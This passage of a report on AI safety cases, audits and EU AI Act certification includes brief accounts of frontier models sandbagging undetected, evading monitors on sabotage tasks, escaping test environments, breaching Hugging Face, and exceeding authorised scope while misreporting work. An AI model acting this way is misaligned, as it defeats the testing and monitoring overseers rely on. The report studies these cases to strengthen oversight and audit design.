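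Under the British rule, the city would have to keep reducing the risk even after meeting the limit. For example, if a second phone call to everyone the chatbot refused cost €8,000 a year and saved ten families €2,000 each, the city should make the calls.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

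The Nimrod aircraft had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the government-commissioned *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and those involved widely assumed that it was safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how this assumption turned the analysis into a paperwork exercise, while the design flaws lay dormant for decades. Although there was an independent adviser, the outsourced work produced a large amount of paper and "missed obvious risks", as Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech published by Britain's Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*.

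Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, many of them to clarify who was responsible and to simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all. One was for a single authority to regulate airworthiness across the armed forces. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that the government agreed to this in principle. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case", so that the people writing it would start from what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the six qualities it should have: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The military kept the old name, but the MAA's manual, *MASSC*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod.

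"Home-grown" is the most useful of the six for the city. City staff should write the argument with the caseworkers, because the software firm would be tempted to assume from the start that its product is safe.

Nimrod does not show that safety cases fail in general, but there is also little rigorous evidence that they work. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson complains that a critique by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson dwells too much on Nimrod, but concedes that it is hard to prove that safety cases have prevented accidents.

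### Three arguments about a frontier model

A frontier developer can similarly argue that releasing a model will not substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into types. The three most relevant today are that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model would not try to cause it.

To show that a model cannot do something dangerous, a developer needs tests in which skilled people try hard to get the dangerous behaviour, with good tools and the filters off. If the model fails at easier versions of a task, it probably cannot manage the real one. This argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for hacking, because its *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access,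 the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model might also fail a test on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.

A developer who argues from safeguards assumes that the model is capable and, in the strictest form of the argument, hostile. They need evidence from people who attack the filters and from tests in which the model is told to get past the monitors. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI has other layers of protection, such as isolating its models from outside networks, but each needs its own evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc,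 2026).

Trust in the model is the hardest of the three to support, because the developer needs to know how the model behaves when it could do harm and nothing would stop it. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This does not establish that the number of flags is now low enough, and the model may have recognised the simulation as a test.

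These arguments can fail together, because a model that hides its aims might also hide its abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from older safety-critical industries to a case study. The case study covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study builds on theoretical sketches of safety cases, so it cannot show how the methods would work on a real release.

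### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several risk reports that resemble safety cases. The first, a pilot, examined whether its models might autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) judged that risk very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed the argument after seeing drafts with and without redactions (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

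In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again read an unredacted version. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried mainly that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

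METR was harsher about another Anthropic report from the same month, on the danger of models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it did so because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

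In these reviews METR mostly analysed evidence that Anthropic had produced. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguishes analysing evidence from generating new facts, and suspects that the two need different skills. He also distinguishes conclusions that rest on published facts from those that rest on facts the reader cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handles this problem well by stating at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

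Companies can still do without outside reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for how it told users about its work. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first.

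OpenAI gave up a launch shortly before its developer conference because of its own tests. This is stronger evidence that its standards have some effect on its decisions than another approval would have been. But Jain's statement contained no scores or thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed narrowly or badly, or whether it would have passed the alignment thresholds OpenAI used before tightening them after the Hugging Face breach. They also could not verify whether staff kept using the model internally or whether commercial reasons contributed to the decision.

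The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time.

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases that staff would write before starting or continuing its most advanced training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team writes a report on flaws in the argument, the team has to answer it, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Assigning someone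 to find flaws is a sensible precaution against another Nimrod, but the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator.

### Thresholds without frequencies

The main objection to safety cases for frontier models is that nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that has never happened. Engineers can calculate how often fuel pipes leak from past records, but they have no record of AI-assisted pandemics. A "very low" probability could therefore mean one in 100 or one in 100,000. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, expected deaths could be anywhere from ten to 10,000.

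Developers also choose how much risk to accept. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can release a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Developers can also rewrite these rules, as OpenAI was doing in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk and to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. Shared criteria would help outsiders compare companies, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 of them, adapted from established risk management, to the written policies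 of 12 companies. But a good policy could go unread, and would then do as little for safety as the Nimrod safety case did.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument at least exposes its assumptions, and METR's reviews support this. METR found the miscounted answer and the overlooked scenario because Anthropic had written down its reasoning. If Anthropic had announced only that the model had passed, METR would have had much less to criticise. But exposing assumptions changes a release only if a competent outsider sees the full argument in time and somebody can act on the objections. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, when Opus 4.6 had been in use for months.

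A developer without frequency data can still set its threshold before testing, give a range of probabilities with reasons, and state which findings would make it withdraw the model. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be free to define their own measures and criteria, rather than only check those the company picked.

The city's task is easier because lost benefit payments are common enough to count. If caseworkers find 60 in the first year instead of 25, they can trace each one to the table row that failed.

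## Certifying products and management systems

Few residents would read a safety case for the benefits chatbot, just as few electric kettle buyers read test reports. Buyers usually rely on a mark or certificate instead. The EU AI Act extends Europe's system of product marks to high-risk AI. Companies can also get a certificate for how they manage their AI, but this certificate proves much less about any one system.

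### From a kettle to a chatbot

EU product laws set "essential requirements" in general terms, for example that a kettle must not give people electric shocks. Engineers need exact limits and test methods, so European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards. If the European Commission finds that a standard matches the law, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows such a "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Makers may choose not to follow the standard, but then they must prove compliance another way.

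The maker puts the design, risk analysis and test results into a technical file. For a kettle, the maker then assesses the product without outside review. For a lift or a pacemaker, a "notified body" usually has to review the product or the maker's quality system. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that a national government has approved to do this. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which on a kettle doesn't show that anyone else has tested it. After that, market surveillance authorities can test products on sale and order recalls.

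The AI Act follows the same steps. Its essential requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates:

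| AI system | Who assesses it before launch | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising emotions | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
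| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | Whoever machinery law requires, under AI rules the Commission has yet to add | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies evaluate hiring and welfare systems too, but among the listed uses, the Act requires this only for biometrics. If the city launches an eligibility chatbot under its own name, it can do so without outside review: it checks its own procedures and technical file, signs the declaration, applies a digital CE mark and registers the system. The Act may therefore require outside review of a system that guesses shoppers' moods but not of one that can cost a family its rent money. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment is limited "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers'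 experience is in product safety and the other listed uses carry different risks. That is a fair reason to start slowly, but it leaves people who depend on benefits with the weaker check.

### Late standards and later dates

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, and they missed the first deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the second deadline as August 2025, but a paper from the Council of the European Union gives August 2026. Only one harmonised standard existed by October 2026, so the two bodies missed the second deadline whichever date is correct.

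The delay in harmonised standards matters most to providers who want to assess themselves. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* reproduces the rule that a biometrics provider must use a notified body if these standards do not exist. National governments were also slow to set up the authorities that approve notified bodies. The 2026 amendments give both delays as reasons for postponing the rules on listed uses by 16 months and those on products by a year.

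To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if national members had approved the draft at the consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "exceptional and temporary" and explains that comments from the consultation will go into the next version. Companies may therefore start using a standard before flaws reported in the consultation are fixed. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

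The one finished standard, EN 18286, has counted as harmonised since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the quality management system in Article 17 but none of the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." A provider can follow a harmonised standard for its own procedures, but not yet for deciding whether its chatbot is accurate enough.

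Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that launches its chatbot in November 2027 might therefore have almost three years to comply, though switching to a new model could end the exemption early. Notified bodies that already assess products such as lifts may temporarily assess the AI in them as well, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the product rules start.

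### A model with no purpose to certify

Because a general-purpose model has no intended purpose, it has no single error rate to put in a declaration. The Act therefore does not require the model's developer to carry out a conformity assessment or apply a CE mark. Developers must instead document their models and inform the companies that build on them. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can use an EU code of practice to show that they comply, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

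Conformity assessment applies again once somebody builds a high-risk system on the model. The system's provider then needs evidence that only the model's developer has. Under Article 25, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will get. Since the 2026 amendments, either can be fined for failing to do so.

If the city instead turns a finished general chatbot into an eligibility checker, the city becomes the provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of use ruling them out could leave the city with all the duties and little of the evidence, so its lawyers should check for one before the city compares prices.

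Where the Act does require a notified body, that body must be approved for the kind of AI it assesses. The amended Act has one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on a language model seems to fit both. Until the Commission clarifies this, a provider should look for a body approved for both.

### Certifying the organisation

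ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation decides which activities to include and assesses their risks. It then works through a list of controls, records its reasons for leaving any out, and audits itself. A certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certification body makes a shorter visit each year.

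Two companion standards appeared in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impacts on people and society, so certifiers cannot pass or fail anyone against it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes, not a model's behaviour. If the city's software firm sets a target of 95% correct answers and its chatbot reaches 88%, a manager could record the shortfall, approve the launch and schedule improvements. A certifier could then find every procedure in order while residents get a wrong answer about one time in eight. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Claude Mythos 5 still exceeded its permitted scope in AISI's cybersecurity test, which the certificate was never meant to rule out.

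The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a firm that can show who approved each change will find the cause of a fault sooner. The city should check which products and offices the certificate covers, and ask for the list of controls the firm left out. It should not accept the certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

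Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft but let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of these employees said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The US House Transportation Committee published those figures in its 2020 investigation.

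The FAA also lacked information. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not know. When MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but nobody told the agency.

This could easily happen with AI. The provider of a hiring tool assesses it without a regulator, so the tool gets less outside scrutiny than Boeing did, and a developer can make a model more capable after outsiders have tested it. In December 2020 Congress required aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and banned interference with employees who act on the agency's behalf. An equivalent rule for AI would require providers to tell their assessor about every late change in what a system can do, and to let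 in-house checkers contact the regulator directly. The AI Act does part of this by extending EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, though this only helps employees who have already decided to speak up.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never ordered an inspection of the implants or examined the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

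In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had been under no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine such records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

A dishonest AI company would find this deception easier. PIP had to hide its silicone before each visit, but an AI company can show the auditor one model and give customers another by changing a line in a settings file. EU law on medical devices now requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, including tests of the product. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and lets them run extra tests, but it doesn't require any audits to be unannounced.

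Audits of a chatbot should include surprise checks, because they are easy to run. An auditor can open an ordinary customer account and send the same test questions from the official audit. The city can write these checks into its contract now and use them every month.

### Certificates without checks

Some certifiers have skipped checks they promised to make. TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck each site every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Untrustworthy sites probably have more to gain from a seal, so a certifier with weak checks may attract them.

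The 2026 case of Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, is less settled. Delve sold software that collects evidence for security certificates and for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve promised to do in days what normally takes weeks or months, and claimed over 1,000 customers. In March 2026, *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that auditors simply signed.

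According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the accusations against Delve draw on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of them were nearly identical. It also says that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that customers who had trusted the company brought a class action. Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker.

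These accusations are not findings by a court or regulator, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats them as unproven. Near-identical reports are weak evidence by themselves, since auditors use templates and these customers all used the same software. Conclusions written before an auditor had seen any evidence would be far more serious. The promised speed should also have worried buyers, because a "Type II" SOC 2 report covers how well controls worked over a period, usually several months, that software cannot shorten.

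The same thing could happen with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because the company under audit pays the certifier and its customers rarely see the working papers. The AI Act forbids notified bodies to act as consultants to the companies they assess, but the ban doesn't cover voluntary certificates. The rule most likely to prevent empty certificates would require an outside body to repeat a sample of each certifier's checks and withdraw the certifier's licence if the results don't match. Accreditation bodies, which approve certifiers, already do some of this by watching certifiers at work. Brundage and colleagues propose a dedicated "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

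IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may themselves be liable. The city can protect itself with an hour's work by confirming that an accreditation body recognises the certifier, then picking one change from the software firm's log and asking for the test results from that day.

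## Choosing and paying an independent auditor

TÜV Rheinland and TRUSTe both took fees from the companies they certified. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, but they have audited companies since the nineteenth century and developed more detailed rules for handling it. Those rules have failed badly several times, but they are a good starting point for AI audits.

### What a financial auditor does

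A company's managers write its accounts and are responsible for their contents. The auditor checks whether the accounts follow published accounting standards. This involves asking banks to confirm how much money the company holds, tracing a sample of sales back to contracts and payments, and testing internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments.

Auditors concentrate on "material" errors, meaning those that could change the decision of somebody who relies on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit, or €5 million if that profit is €100 million.

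A full audit gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. The auditor tells shareholders whether the accounts are sound, sound except for a stated problem, or unreliable, and can decline to give an opinion if there is too little evidence. In a cheaper "review", an accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures. This gives "limited assurance", and the accountant reports only that nothing suggested a material error. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them.

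Brundage and colleagues treat a developer's published safety report, often called a system card, as the counterpart of the accounts. The other parts of a financial audit have weaker counterparts:

| Part of a financial audit | Nearest counterpart in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' accounts | The developer's safety report | Claims specific enough to be wrong |
| Accounting standards | The developer's own policy, the law and industry practice | Detailed criteria that everyone accepts |
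| Bank confirmations and tests of controls | Repeated evaluations, computing records and staff interviews | A right to see them without the developer's consent |
| Materiality | A difference that would change a decision to release or use the model | An agreed threshold |
| Opinion for shareholders | Full report for the board, with a public summary | Freedom from the developer's control over publication |
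| PCAOB inspections | A proposed "auditor of auditors" | The organisation itself |

Suppose a safety report claims that a model's filters block 99% of requests for help with weapons, and an auditor measures 98.5%. That difference means 15 requests in every thousand get through instead of ten, which is 50% more. Before testing, the developer and auditor should therefore agree how large a difference would count as material for each claim. They cannot do this for a vague claim such as "our safeguards are robust". Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders mostly measure what models do and seldom verify developers' claims, partly because the claims are too vague to verify.

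An auditor also needs a way to report missing evidence. Accountants who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to go further and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, turned some of this into working documents, including interview questions, a scoring grid and a report template based on accounting practice. They tested the documents on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear how well an ordinary auditor could use the documents. They also count anyone outside the team that built a system as a third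 party, which could include another employee of the same company, so a client who adopts their documents should use a stricter definition.

### Enron, Wirecard and Facebook

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts in partnerships it controlled, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen sometimes audited arrangements it had helped to design. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

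Brundage and colleagues mention that some fields limit any one client to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, to keep auditors from depending on a few large clients. Such a limit would not have helped with Enron, whose $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The dependence was in Andersen's Houston office, where the account mattered far more to the partners who ran it than to the firm as a whole. An AI audit firm should therefore apply any limit to each office and lead auditor as well as to the whole firm, and should not sell consulting to companies it audits.

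In 2002, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. Conflicts of interest have continued, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures too mechanically.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by accepting a developer's spreadsheet of its training runs without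 asking the cloud company that rents out the computers.

The third case is closer to an AI audit because it concerned a company's procedures. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In 2014 a quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and its maker passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Guardian reported this in December 2015. PwC's assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 still found Facebook's privacy controls effective, and the public version contained no sign of the problem. The data transfer became a worldwide scandal in March 2018.

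PwC had assessed controls that Facebook had chosen and described, and had relied heavily on statements from Facebook's managers. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on managers' assertions. Anyone who commissions an audit of an AI developer can write both rules into the contract. The auditor should also examine what outside companies do with their access to the model, since Facebook's controls failed there.

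### The Gujarat experiment

These cases show that auditors can fail, but not how often their fees are the cause. The best evidence on that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories' environmental auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

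The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
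- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from about $700 to $1,050 an audit.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke. The colleges measured the same factories and found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

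Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the fund paid them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced those limits. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off power, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but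 in fewer than 10% of cases where it was over the limit but less than one and a half times it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. The reforms also seem to depend on each other, because an auditor can accept a higher fee without taking more readings, and an auditor chosen at random will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work.

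The results probably carry over best to AI audits that measure something simple, such as selection rates in hiring or the accuracy of a chatbot. Rechecking is even easier for software than for factory emissions, because a second assessor can put the same questions to the same version of a model on the same day. The results are a weaker guide to audits of frontier developers. No laboratory can measure whether a safety argument is sound, and few audit firms could take part in a random draw, whereas the Gujarat trial involved 42 in its first year. Auditors also need months to learn how a large developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of effort. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, but an honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody can act on it.

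The European city with the benefits chatbot could copy the system without waiting for a law. It could join nine other cities in a shared fund that picks each city's auditor at random and pays a flat fee for marking 500 answers. A second assessor would re-mark 100 of them without telling the auditor which ones. The auditor would earn a bonus for accuracy.

### Four levels of assurance

A client also has to decide how much work to pay for. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers, called AI Assurance Levels, show what more money buys:

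| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can detect | Rough cost | Outlook in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, decision records and staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective use of good results, and policies that staff ignore | $1 million or more | Feasible by mid-2026 with investment |
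| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

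The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon, and the costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI. Level 4 is meant for extreme cases, such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

The assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Level 1 resembles an accountant's review more than a full audit, and would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

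Auditors at Levels 1 and 2 assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving them, so a company as dishonest as Wirecard might pass both. This assumption saves work and is reasonable for many purposes, but a government that relies on a Level 1 or 2 audit to protect the public should know that it doesn't check for fraud.

Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, but only at Level 3 and above. The Gujarat results suggest that lower levels need this rule too. The auditors there took simple readings with standard equipment, yet their reports were badly wrong when the factories chose and paid them. Independent payment is at least as important for a cheap audit as for an expensive one, because the auditor has less evidence to help them resist pressure from the client.

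### Who should pay?

Most companies that undergo an audit choose and pay their own auditor. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term "third party" for assessors who have no contract with the organisation they check, which would make most financial auditors second parties. This definition is stricter than ISO's, but it rightly focuses on the contract, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still soften a report to be hired again next year. X replaced FTI Consulting after a critical DSA audit, which shows that this concern is reasonable.

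| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited company | Simple to arrange, and the company has the money | It can replace a critical auditor |
| Insurer | It loses money if the auditor underestimates a risk it covers | It has little reason to care about harms outside the policy |
| Levy on developers | No developer pays its own auditor directly | Somebody must set fees and assign auditors fairly |
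| State, from taxes | It can order audits that no company or insurer wants | Low salaries and political pressure |

Some evidence suggests that having a report's users pay for it makes a difference. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

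Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, but their policies cap how much they can lose. If a policy pays at most $100 million and an accident causes $10 billion in damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI altogether. Insurers could pay for audits of everyday risks, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, but they are poorly suited to overseeing catastrophic risks.

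The state already pays for some of this work through AISI, which has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an office that depends on ministers for its budget may find it hard to criticise a company the government wants to attract.

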